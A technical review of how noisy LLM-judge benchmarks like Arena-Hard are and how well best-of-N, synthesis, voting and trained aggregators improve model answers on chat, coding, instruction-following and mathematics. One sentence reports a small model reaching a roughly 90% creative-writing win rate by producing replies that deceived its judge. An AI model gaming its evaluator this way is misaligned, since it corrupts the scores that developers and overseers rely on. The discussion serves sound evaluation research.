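On the first version's leaderboard, Li, Chiang and colleagues give Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a score of 55.7, with a 95% interval from 52.8 to 58.4. Most other models near the middle have intervals of similar width. Among 20 well-known models, 87.4% of pairs had intervals that didn't overlap, compared with 22.6% on MT-Bench, an older judged benchmark. But those models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4-Turbo, a much wider gap than the one between best-of-eight and the model it samples from.

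If two scores each have an interval of ±2.5 points and their errors are independent, the difference between them has an interval of about ±3.5 points. A developer can narrow that interval by comparing the single and aggregated replies prompt by prompt. A prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so part of the variation cancels.

### Judging identical replies again

A score also depends on how consistently the judge gives the same verdict on the same replies. Yorke tested this on the 500 hard prompts of version 2.0, using one fixed reply to each prompt from GPT-4.1 mini (the candidate) and one from o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged these replies three times on the same day, with Arena-Hard's standard instructions and a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how random the output is, but models that run on a provider's servers can give different outputs for the same input even at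 zero.

The three scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, on a scale that Yorke defined with equal steps between the five verdicts. Each prompt's outcome is a win, tie or loss after averaging the verdicts from the two orders. On average, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between two runs. The changes mostly cancelled out: of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards the candidate and 49 towards the baseline. Only about 2% of prompts switched between a win and a loss, and the other changes were into or out of a tie.

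The rise of 1.2 points from the first run to the second had a 95% interval of 0.05 to 2.39, which excludes zero. If the developer had introduced an aggregation method between those runs, the rise could have been mistaken for a statistically significant gain from the method.

Close calls caused most of the instability. When a prompt's two verdicts balanced exactly, its outcome changed 43% of the time on a rerun, compared with about 5% for prompts with the most decisive verdicts. Close calls were common because Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores. A comparison between less evenly matched models would probably be steadier.

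Yorke also changed the judge's instructions in eight combinations and ran each at least twice. Asking for a verdict without any reasoning lowered the score by 4.09 points and raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. That version also left out several other instructions, including the one to write an answer first, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. Telling the judge to put accuracy first lowered the score by only 0.49 points, but 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the standard instructions. In an earlier test, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by 0.18 points and changed 38.3% of outcomes. Only 26.4% of prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs with GPT-4.1.

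A one-point shift in score can change a model's rank. Yorke applied Arena-Hard's own scoring method to the three standard runs and added the published verdicts on 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. Its rank varied because several models ranked near it had scores within about two points of its own.

One prompt was a programming problem with three worked examples, so Yorke could test the programs. The candidate's program failed all three examples and o3-mini's passed them. The judge still gave the candidate a decisive win in one run, then reversed that verdict when the run was repeated unchanged three months later. Under the first verdict, an aggregation method that replaced the failing program with a working one could not have raised the score, because the candidate already had a decisive win. This is a single case, and Yorke doesn't estimate how often it happens.

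### How much depends on the choice of judge

Repeating one judge can't reveal whether another judge would agree with it. Anand separates these sources of variation. For a comparison with n_i prompts, n_j judges and n_r runs, the error variance of a system's score is

σ_δ² = σ_si²/n_i + σ_sj²/n_j + σ_sij²/(n_i·n_j) + σ_e²/(n_i·n_j·n_r)

The first term is large if systems do well on different prompts, and the second is large if judges favour different systems. The third covers preferences that a judge has only on particular prompts, and the last covers changes from run to run. Adding prompts never reduces the second term, because it doesn't contain n_i. A score difference between two systems is detectable at the usual 95% level if it is at least 1.96 · √(2σ_δ²).

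To measure these terms for win rates, Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts, twice in each order. Anand estimated σ_sj² at 0.0011. With one judge, this variance alone makes the smallest detectable difference 9.2 points, even with unlimited prompts. With 500 prompts, it is 10.1 points for one judge and 7.5 for two. Anand also collected 53 win-rate improvements from published papers. Their median was 7.0 points, and 70% were smaller than one judge could detect with the number of prompts used.

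The 10-point threshold applies to the claim that judges in general would prefer one system. A developer may only want to know whether the benchmark's own judge would prefer that system on other prompts of the same kind. Removing the judge term from Anand's figures lowers the threshold to √(10.1² − 9.2²), or about 4 points, which is close to the ±3.5 from the bootstrap intervals. Both thresholds may be too strict for aggregation, because a model and its own best-of-eight are more alike than two unrelated models, so judges have less reason to disagree about them.

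These are rough guides for Arena-Hard, since Anand used a different baseline and different instructions, and counted simple wins without the threefold weight. Only 11 systems and 19 prompts had complete data in the final analysis. In a separate experiment, judges scored single replies from 0 to 5, and 17 of the prompts came from Arena-Hard. Those prompts separated recent models comparatively well, as differences between systems made up 15.7% of the variation in scores, compared with 1.9% to 4.2% on the other three prompt sets.

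Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) are more critical of Arena-Hard in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They had four judges rate replies to its prompts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and give an overall verdict. They then used regression to predict the verdict from the five ratings. This left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90.5% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished one quality from another. Yet after Arena-Hard's code converted the verdicts into model scores, the five criteria explained over 99% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the conversion produces stable rankings by hiding the underlying uncertainty.

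The results can be read less harshly. A judge can consistently give conciseness more weight on one prompt than on another, so unexplained variance isn't necessarily random. The criteria may correlate partly because strong models tend to be better on all of them. An average over 500 prompts should also be more stable than a single verdict. The four judges weren't Arena-Hard's default judges.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, questions another kind of statistic in the same study, a measure of internal consistency. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short answers against checklists and calculated a related coefficient. It was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks, so it gave almost no information about the judge. In simulations with a fixed error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers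 differed in quality. Zhu accepts that comparing judges on the same benchmark, as Feuer and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Aggregation experiments still face it, because if eight samples for a prompt are nearly alike, their scores will look unreliable even if the judge is good.

### How large a gain has to be

The estimates so far give four different thresholds:

| What could explain the difference | Size in points | Basis |
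|---|---|---|
| The same judge, repeating itself on the same replies | 0.5 to 1.2 | Three runs by Yorke |
| The choice of prompts, for two scores with independent errors | About 3.5 | Arena-Hard's bootstrap intervals |
| The choice of prompts, with one fixed judge | About 4 | Calculated from Anand |
| The choice of prompts and of judge | About 10 | Anand, for 500 prompts |

A one-point gain from aggregation could therefore be just variation between runs. Confirming a gain of two or three points requires a prompt-by-prompt comparison and preferably repeated runs. A gain of four or more points is probably real for that judge, but it would have to be much larger to show, without other evidence, that other judges would agree.

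In the earlier worked example, best-of-eight with a fairly weak selector beat single samples 54% of the time. For a model level with the baseline, this is a gain of four points. If the threshold is also about four points, a true gain of that size will pass it only about half the time, so a single flat result is weak evidence that the replies failed to improve. A true gain would have to be about six points to pass the threshold in 80% of tests.

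Improvements are also harder to detect in strong models. The example's improvement of 0.17 in log-odds raises a score from 50% to 54%, but from 90% to only 91.4%. The gain at 90% is about a third as large as at 50%, while the random error is still about 60% as large. A developer can avoid this by using the model's own single replies as the baseline, so that the comparison starts at 50%.

A high score can also be misleading. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes a small model that reached a win rate of about 90% on creative writing with replies that deceived the judge.

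Averaging over many prompts can recover small differences. Yorke's results partly support this, because a fifth of the outcomes changed but the total moved by only about a point. Averaging also reduces the effect of having only five possible verdicts. A slightly better reply leaves the verdict unchanged on most prompts, but it will change some verdicts where the candidate and the baseline are almost level, and these changes add up over hundreds of prompts.

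Each kind of averaging reduces a different error. Yorke's three scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 0.85. Averaging ten runs on each side lowers it to 0.27, which is small enough to distinguish a one-point gain from the judge's inconsistency. Reliable verdicts on individual prompts can take more trials. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that, on average, 13.6% of single verdicts flip at a temperature of 1, and that the least stable 28% of questions need 15 or more trials each for 90% fidelity.

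Reruns don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts, but using four times as many prompts would cut that threshold from about four points to two. Only adding judges reduces the uncertainty that comes from their disagreement, and using four would halve the 9.2 points. Anand calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of judge calls on 0-to-5 ratings, and it was always a single run with more prompts and more judges. For 120 calls on MT-Bench, the best split was 30 prompts and four judges.

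Averaging more verdicts does not remove an error that the judges share. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found two widely used judges that had a strong position bias even though their verdicts were repeatable, with a reliability above 0.95. Swapping the order of the replies addresses position bias. But if judges undervalue the kind of improvement that aggregation makes, more runs will make the estimate of that improvement more precise, and it will still be too low.

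## Experiments on coding and checkable instructions

A test suite almost always gives the same result when run twice on the same program, so experiments with checkable answers avoid most of the judge noise that affects Arena-Hard. Their results still depend on which problems the benchmark includes. Several of the coding results below come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. One study uses only 50 of these problems, so each is worth two percentage points.

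### Comparing programs with different text

Correct programs rarely have the same text, so a vote has to compare their outputs on the same inputs. This requires valid inputs but not the right outputs, and it fails when most of the programs share a bug. A model can also write tests, each with an input and an expected output, and the system can count how many each program passes. If the model gets an expected output wrong, the test penalises correct programs. For example, a test that expects 5 as the second-largest number in [5, 5, 3] would favour programs that don't remove duplicates. Finally, a model can read the programs without running them and either pick one or write a better one.

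The problem disappears if the answer is a program's output. Each of the 800 questions in CruxEval-O gives a Python function and an input and asks what the function returns. In *Joint Consistency*, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of combining the answers that Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, gave to these questions. A single sample was right 71.3% of the time, and a majority vote of 24 samples was right 76.4% of the time. Weighting each vote by a judge model's score for the reasoning behind it raised accuracy to 78.1%.

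Joint Consistency, their own method, reached 80.5% by also having the judge compare samples in pairs. It groups the samples by final answer and returns the answer k with the highest value of

μ · Σᵢ hᵢ + Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) · (average over i of √pᵢⱼ)²

Here i runs over the samples that gave answer k, and j over all samples. The judge's score for sample i alone is hᵢ, its estimate of the probability that i is better than j is pᵢⱼ, and nⱼ is the number of samples with the same answer as j. The constant μ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favors popular answers because it sums more scores for them. The second term uses averages, so popularity doesn't help, and a rare answer can win if its reasoning beats most of the alternatives.

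In one example from a mathematics contest, two of six samples answered 128 and only one gave the correct answer, 254. A vote returned 128 and the sample with the highest individual score answered 0, but Joint Consistency chose 254. On CruxEval-O, Joint Consistency's lead over the weighted vote grew from 0.4 points with four samples to 2.4 points with 24.

### Selecting programs with tests

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, used generated tests to select programs for 167 LiveCodeBench problems. Each problem has a few public tests, which a system may run, and many private ones, which help decide the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from Google, wrote 12 more tests per problem in the style of the public ones. The system then returned the program that passed the most public and generated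 tests. When Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the programs, accuracy rose as it sampled more of them.

Gu and colleagues also tried selecting programs with the private tests, which raised accuracy from 62.2% with one sample to 77.8% with eight. The higher figure is the coverage of eight samples, since none of the eight programs was correct on the other 37 problems. A real system can't run the private tests, so it is unlikely to score that high.

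The main comparison was between sampling programs independently and sampling them sequentially, where the model is given its last program, or all its earlier ones, and writes another. In some runs, it was also given the error messages from the public tests. Independent sampling did better, partly because a selector chose among its programs, while sequential sampling normally returns the last one. Using the same selector on the sequential programs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Longer prompts didn't cause the remaining gap, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code left accuracy about the same.

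The most likely cause was a lack of variety. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, although it had received an error message each time. Gu and colleagues measured variety more generally with cosine similarity, which compares vectors representing two texts and equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. For programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the similarity averaged 0.88 between independent samples and 0.96 between sequential ones.

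Even the independent programs look very similar by this measure, yet drawing eight of them raised the best possible score by more than 15 points. Programs that differ by one character can have opposite scores, because that character can decide whether a program passes its tests. Such a small detail would rarely change the quality of a reply to the horse question as much. The similarity of samples should therefore be judged by how much their scores differ, and text similarity alone can't show that chat samples are too alike to be worth combining.

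### Selecting or rewriting programs by reading them

Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, tested methods in which a model reads the programs, which are run only for the final grading. They used 50 problems from a newer LiveCodeBench release, three open models and three random seeds. The model that wrote the programs also picked one in best-of-N and rewrote them in synthesis.

ODSA, short for Orchestrated Discovery and Self-Aggregation, uses one copy of the model as an orchestrator to direct the others. The orchestrator never attempts the problem itself. It can have another copy try a different approach, have a copy compare several programs and write a better one, or propose a program as final. A verifier then assumes that the proposed program is wrong and looks for a counterexample. If the verifier disputes the program, it writes a competing one and the search continues, up to a limit of five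 proposals.

Meng and Zhang gave the methods similar budgets. For Gemma 4 31B-IT, each cost roughly 18 times as much as writing a single program.

| Model | Single program | Best-of-N | Synthesis | ODSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B-IT | 81.3% | 78.7% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.7% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.3% |

Best-of-N changed accuracy by between −2.6 and +1.3 points, even though the benchmark marks programs automatically. Synthesis added 8.7 points for Gemma and 3.3 for GPT-OSS, while DeepSeek had almost no room to improve. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that models are better at writing answers than at judging them. The extra thinking that goes into a rewrite probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because accuracy fell for all three models when they criticised and revised a single program once. With 50 problems,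 though, Gemma's 14-point gain from ODSA amounts to seven problems, and the smaller differences could easily be noise.

A model that selects among answers by reading them can choose better when it has more evidence to read. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an experiment with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The record of an agent's attempt includes the output of the commands it ran, so the selecting model can read error messages and test results.

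On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a command-line terminal, five copies of Nemotron 3.5 Super attempt each task independently. The same model then reads the records of two attempts at a time and grades each on a 20-step scale for three things: whether the agent met the requirements, whether the output supports success, and whether errors remain. The system averages the 20 grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each, and also averages over both orders of presentation. It first compares the attempts in a ring, each with its two neighbours, and then compares the two strongest with all the others. It selects the attempt with the highest average preference.

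Selecting among several attempts raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 71.9%. On DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks, using five attempts raised accuracy from 24.6% to 34.5%. The gains were only 1.1 to 2.4 points on three versions of SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in existing software. Those tests used three attempts per task, but the smaller number can't fully explain the smaller gains, because three attempts added 8.3 points on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. On BrowseComp, the selector closed about 70% of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage.

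### One prompt with three constraints

Suppose the prompt is "Should I buy a horse?", with instructions to answer in exactly three bullet points, use fewer than 60 words and avoid commas. Three samples might turn out like this:

| Sample | Three bullet points | Fewer than 60 words | No commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No: "feed, stabling and vet bills" |
| B | Yes | No: 74 words | Yes |
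| C | No: four | Yes | Yes |

The samples break different constraints because different random choices led to each mistake. Sample A listed three costs, B added a sentence about leasing, and C put leasing in a separate bullet point. Selection can't help, since every sample breaks a constraint. But a model that reads all three, along with a checker's report on each, can meet every constraint by taking A and changing its list of costs to "feed and stabling and vet bills".

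How much merging improves the score depends on whether the benchmark counts individual constraints or whole prompts. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports strict accuracy on IFEval and IFBench both ways. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints that the replies meet, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose reply meets every constraint. Each sample in the table scores two thirds at the instruction level and zero at the prompt level, so merging them gains 33 points on the first measure and 100 on the second.

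If a model meets each of three constraints 80% of the time, independently, a single reply meets all three 51% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight replies does so is 99.7%, so a system that runs the right checks would nearly always find one. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* introduces ScaledIF, an extension of IFEval with up to ten instructions per prompt. With ten constraints at the same 80%, a single reply meets them all 11% of the time, and at least one of eight does so 60% of the time. But each constraint is almost certainly met by at least one of the eight replies, so a good editor could do much better by combining them than by picking one.

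These figures assume that failures are independent. If the model meets one of the three constraints only 5% of the time, perhaps because it miscounts words, at least one of eight replies meets all three just 23% of the time. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) introduces ManyIFEval, a benchmark with a balanced number of prompts at each instruction count, which makes it better suited than IFEval to studying how accuracy changes as instructions are added.

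*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) also adapts best-of-N to this kind of task. The model rewrites an existing reply several times instead of drawing fresh ones, and the system picks from the rewrites. Few published studies measure what aggregation adds on the original IFEval or on IFBench, so the calculations above are predictions. NVIDIA, for instance, draws eight replies to each IFBench prompt but averages their scores rather than combining them. On average, Nemotron 3.5 Super meets 70.9% of the constraints. Keeping the reply that passes the most checks could only raise that figure, but in a fair test the system would have to work out the checks from the prompt.

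### Training a model to aggregate

An answer key can also provide rewards for training. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, used such rewards to train AggLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that reads eight solutions to a mathematics problem and writes a final one. They tell the model in its prompt that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct.

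Training uses reinforcement learning. For each set of eight solutions, the model writes eight combined answers, and a program gives a reward of 1 to those that match the answer key and 0 to the rest. If five of the eight solutions give 12 and three correctly give 18, copying the most common answer gets a reward of 0. To get a reward of 1, the model has to find the mistake behind 12 or recognise that the reasoning behind 18 is sound.

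In most sets of answers, the most common answer is right, so a model can succeed by copying it and doesn't learn to do more. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained AggLM on every hard set, meaning one where the most common answer is wrong, and half as many easy ones. With this mixture, AggLM scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It scored 46.7% when they kept all the easy sets, which outnumbered the hard ones by 2.7 to 1, and 46.1% with only hard sets, which provide few rewards to learn from.

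The table gives the results for eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, the model from which AggLM was trained. Each competition has 30 problems.

| Competition | Single sample | Majority vote | Same model, untrained as aggregator | AggLM | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
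| HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% | 44.3% |

On AIME 2025, voting closed about 40% of the gap between single-sample accuracy and coverage, and AggLM closed 56%. AggLM's advantage over voting was largest when the solutions disagreed most. AggLM also beat voting by 0.8 to 8.4 points on solutions from the stronger Qwen3-8B, although it wasn't trained on any of that model's solutions.

AggLM learns from solutions written by a fixed generator. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) instead train one model to both generate and aggregate solutions, using a method called ParaGator. The final answer earns a reward if it is correct, as before. The first attempts earn a reward as a group if at least one is correct, because the aggregator needs only one good solution to work from.

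In detail, the model makes N attempts, of which W are wrong. The training method considers every possible group of k attempts, and μ is the share of groups that contain a correct one. The adjustment for each attempt is then

correct: 1 − μ

wrong: 1 − μ − C(W−1, k−1) / C(N−1, k−1)

The fraction is the chance that a group containing this wrong attempt has no correct one. With eight attempts, two of them correct, and groups of four, the adjustment is +0.21 for each correct attempt and −0.07 for each wrong one. If seven of the eight are correct, every group of four succeeds and all the adjustments are zero. Ordinary training would keep pushing the model towards the solution it already prefers, making its attempts more alike.

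Aggarwal and colleagues tested ParaGator on Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and averaged the results over four sets of competition problems. Before training, aggregation lowered accuracy from 15.5% for a single sample to 14.3% after one round and 11.5% after three. After training with ParaGator, aggregation raised accuracy from 26.2% to 30.3% after one round and 34.0% after three. Training only the aggregator, as Zhao and colleagues did, gave 31.5% after three rounds. On AIME 2025, the coverage of four samples was 32.4% with ParaGator and 28.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the group reward seems to have produced more useful variety.

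Before these experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues had found that repeated aggregation with two existing models never exceeded the coverage of the first four samples. They concluded that a model can't build a correct solution out of incorrect ones. Their training results make this less certain, because after aggregator-only training, three rounds of aggregation reached 31.5%, while the coverage of four first attempts averaged 27.4%. But the later rounds may have drawn on more than four of the first attempts, so the results don't prove that a model can build a correct solution this way.

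### Knowledge questions

Factual questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" have definite answers, and a grader with the answer key can mark replies almost as reliably as for a mathematics problem. If a checkable answer were enough for voting to help, voting should help on these questions too. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested this with five reasoning models, without search access, on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric. A language model compared the answers with the key, and people disagreed with its grading in only 2 of 300 cases.

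Increasing the number of votes from 1 to 15 didn't consistently raise accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini showed no change. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 gained about one point from the first five votes and nothing after that. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, gaining four points on SimpleQA with 15 votes.

A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so another attempt can succeed where the last one failed. A model that never learned who won an award can't work it out from the question. Zhao, Hooi and Ng express this as a limit on any procedure that only queries one fixed model:

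I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

Here A is the correct answer, R the final reply, M the trained model and c the prompt. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so the reply can't reveal more about the answer than the model does. If m answers are equally likely given the prompt, it follows that

P(wrong) ≥ 1 − [I(A; M | c) + ln 2] / ln m

If a question has 1,000 possible answers and the model has no information about which is right, the reply will be wrong at least 90% of the time, however many samples the system draws. This limit applies equally to voting, synthesis and selection by the same model, but not to a system that can look things up. Letting GPT-5 mini reason for longer raised its accuracy on 200 difficult research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% when it had a search tool, but made no difference when it didn't.

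An answer key therefore lets a benchmark measure an improvement but doesn't produce one. Voting probably failed on the factual questions because the models often didn't know the answers. Meng and Zhang's best-of-N probably gained so little because it had no tests to run. Weak selection could also cause poor results on chat, which is a reason to check the selector before attributing those results to the judge that grades the replies.

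Voting did improve the answers to factual questions in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. With 15 votes, GPT-5 mini gave wrong answers to about 8% fewer of the questions, and the distilled DeepSeek model to over 15% fewer. Most of the time, the vote had replaced a wrong answer with an admission that the model didn't know. Someone asking about the award would be better off with that admission, but both replies score zero on accuracy.

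## Voting over open-ended answers

Voting on free text, such as replies to "Should I buy a horse?", requires a measure of how well two replies agree. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, return the sample y with the highest average agreement:

(1/N) · Σⱼ u(y, yⱼ)

Here u(y, yⱼ) measures how well sample y agrees with sample yⱼ. If u is 1 when two final answers are identical and 0 otherwise, the formula gives a majority vote. For free text, the result depends heavily on u.

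### Asking the model or counting shared words

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the samples in one prompt and ask the model which is the most consistent with the rest. One question called for a list of names, and no two samples gave the same list. The model picked the sample whose names appeared most often in the others.

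With eight samples from PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this method scored 90.2%, compared with 90.4% for an exact vote and 85.7% for a single reply. Accuracy fell with 16 samples, perhaps because the model counts imperfectly and handles long prompts less well. The method also raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 62.1% to 67.7%. On summaries of government reports, it raised the word overlap with an expert's summary from 38.8 to 40.2. Asking for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised it further, to 42.4.

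Universal self-consistency has to process every sample again in a new prompt. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) reduces this computation by appending a few trained tokens to each sample and using the tokens' vectors to select one sample.

*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) uses shared wording instead. It treats the samples as points in a graph and links every pair. Each link's weight is the sum of three overlaps, for single words, pairs of neighbouring words and runs of three words. Each overlap is the number of items in both samples divided by the number of distinct items across the two. "Lease a horse first" and "Lease a pony first" share three of five words, one of five pairs and none of four runs of three, so their link has a weight of 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.8.

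ModeX then splits the graph in two where the links are weak, keeps the side with more samples, and repeats. It stops when the weight of the links across the split is at least 0.8 times the total link weight of the samples on the more weakly linked side. It then returns the sample with the strongest links to the rest of the remaining group.

With 16 samples from a Qwen model, ModeX raised accuracy from 71.0% to 78.0% on MATH-500 and from 69.9% to 75.6% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest probability also scored 78.0% on MATH-500, and choosing with a reward model scored 82.0%. Choi and Li call their tasks open-ended because the full texts vary, but they tested only mathematics, code and summaries, which all have a reference or a test suite.

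### Clustering replies by meaning

Two replies can give the same advice in different words, which ModeX would treat as disagreement. Ahmed and Elafifi therefore compare meanings, using the following steps:

1. Draw N samples.
2. Turn each reply into a vector with an embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. For mathematics, use only the final answer.
3. Calculate the distance between each pair of vectors as 1 minus their cosine similarity.
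4. Put each sample in its own cluster. Merge the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members, and repeat until only one cluster is left.
5. Find the largest jump from one merge distance to the next, and undo every merge after that jump.
6. Take the largest cluster and return its medoid, the reply most similar on average to the others in the cluster. For mathematics, return the cluster's most common answer.

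Suppose five replies to the horse question merge at distances of 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.40. The largest jump is from 0.08 to 0.40, so the system undoes the last merge. If this leaves four replies that suggest leasing first and one that says to buy, the system returns the most typical of the four, even if the fifth gives better advice.

### Large gains on mathematics, small ones on advice

Ahmed and Elafifi tested the method on 250 prompts at three levels of checkability: 50 mathematics problems with exact answers, 80 questions with prose reference answers (76 from TruthfulQA), and 120 open-ended prompts with no correct answer. They had three small instruction-tuned models each write 64 replies per prompt, then took votes over the first 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. GPT-4o mini graded the prose answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the best result across these sample counts, averaged over two full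 runs.

| Model | Mathematics, single reply | Mathematics, cluster vote | Open-ended, single reply | Open-ended, cluster vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 74% | 7.62 | 7.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 52% | 7.83 | 8.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19% | 29% | 7.92 | 8.10 |

Voting added 10 to 29 percentage points on mathematics and at most 0.30 judge points on open-ended prompts. Picking the best sample count after seeing the results slightly overstates the benefit of voting. In the main run with Qwen, the open-ended gain was distinguishable from zero only at 64 samples. Universal self-consistency gained 0.33 points with eight samples and nothing with 64. Neither method made a measurable difference on the questions with prose references.

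### The argument that the samples are too alike

Ahmed and Elafifi's explanation is that the open-ended samples are so alike that a vote has almost nothing to choose between. For the typical open-ended prompt, 97% of the Qwen model's samples fell in one cluster, compared with 38% for the base model, which had not been through instruction tuning (training on example prompts and replies). For a tuned Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the figure was 100%, though on only 20 prompts.

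They also tested other possible causes. Returning the medoid of all 64 samples instead of clustering them scored almost the same, so the clustering step was probably not at fault. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 made the samples more varied but lowered the score of a single reply by 0.81 points. Voting recovered only 0.17 points, which left the result 0.64 points below a single reply at temperature 1.0.

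The base model showed a similar trade-off. On 40 open-ended prompts, voting raised its score from 5.53 to 6.20, a larger gain than any tuned model made, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A single reply from the tuned model still scored higher, at 7.75. The base model may have lost some points for formatting because it didn't receive the prompts in the chat format.

A judge that couldn't distinguish good replies from bad would also produce a small gain. Ahmed and Elafifi each graded 100 open-ended replies without seeing the judge's scores, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the judge's. But they chose those replies to cover the whole range of scores, so the judge could match their ratings this well and still fail to distinguish between two good replies to the same prompt.

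The judge scored only the replies that the methods selected, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the 64 replies to each prompt vary in quality. A vote returns a typical reply, which would score close to the average even if a few of the others were much better. The small gain therefore shows that this kind of vote helps little on these prompts, but a method that selects for quality might still find better replies.

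### What the cluster shares measure

The figures of 97% and 38% may not be directly comparable. Ahmed and Elafifi report eight samples per prompt for both, but eight samples cannot produce a median share of 97%, which matches 62 out of 64. The number of samples matters because one unusual reply lowers the share to 88% in a pool of eight but only to 98% in a pool of 64. The gap was much smaller on the separate set of 40 prompts, where the shares were 100% for the tuned model and 75% for the base model.

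Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that replies with the same template can land in one cluster even if their content differs. On the horse question, for example, all 64 replies opened with the same framing and 98% fell in one cluster, but they listed different factors to consider. Those factors are the substance of the advice for someone deciding whether to buy a horse.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how similar two replies to the same prompt can look when their ideas differ. A language model sorted replies to 15 prompts by their core idea. Pairs with different ideas had a median cosine similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them exceeded 0.8. Replies to unrelated prompts had a median of about 0.11. Much of the similarity between two replies can therefore come from answering the same question. They used a different embedding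 model from Ahmed and Elafifi, so the exact numbers don't apply to Ahmed and Elafifi's results.

Similar text also can't by itself explain why voting works better on mathematics. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using the same embedding model as Ahmed and Elafifi. After tuning, 16 solutions to a GSM8K problem were as varied as about 1.3 completely different texts, compared with 2.6 for 16 stories. The mathematics samples were more alike, but a vote counts only their final answers, which can still differ.

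### Does the narrowing continue in larger models?

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled each story's location, genre and six other features. These labels mostly describe content, so shared templates affect the measured variety less. The stories became more varied with model size among base models but less varied among tuned models.

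This also helps separate the effect of tuning from that of competence. If competence alone made replies more alike, larger base models should give less varied replies too. Springer and colleagues also found that tuning on more examples reduced variety further. They suggest that a model learns the narrow range of subjects in its tuning data along with the desired way of replying.

Their remedy is to put labels for features such as topic before each document in the original training data. During tuning, the model sees the labels but isn't trained to predict them, so it learns how to reply without narrowing its choice of subject. When it answers a prompt, it first writes labels and then a reply that fits them. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the tuned and base models.

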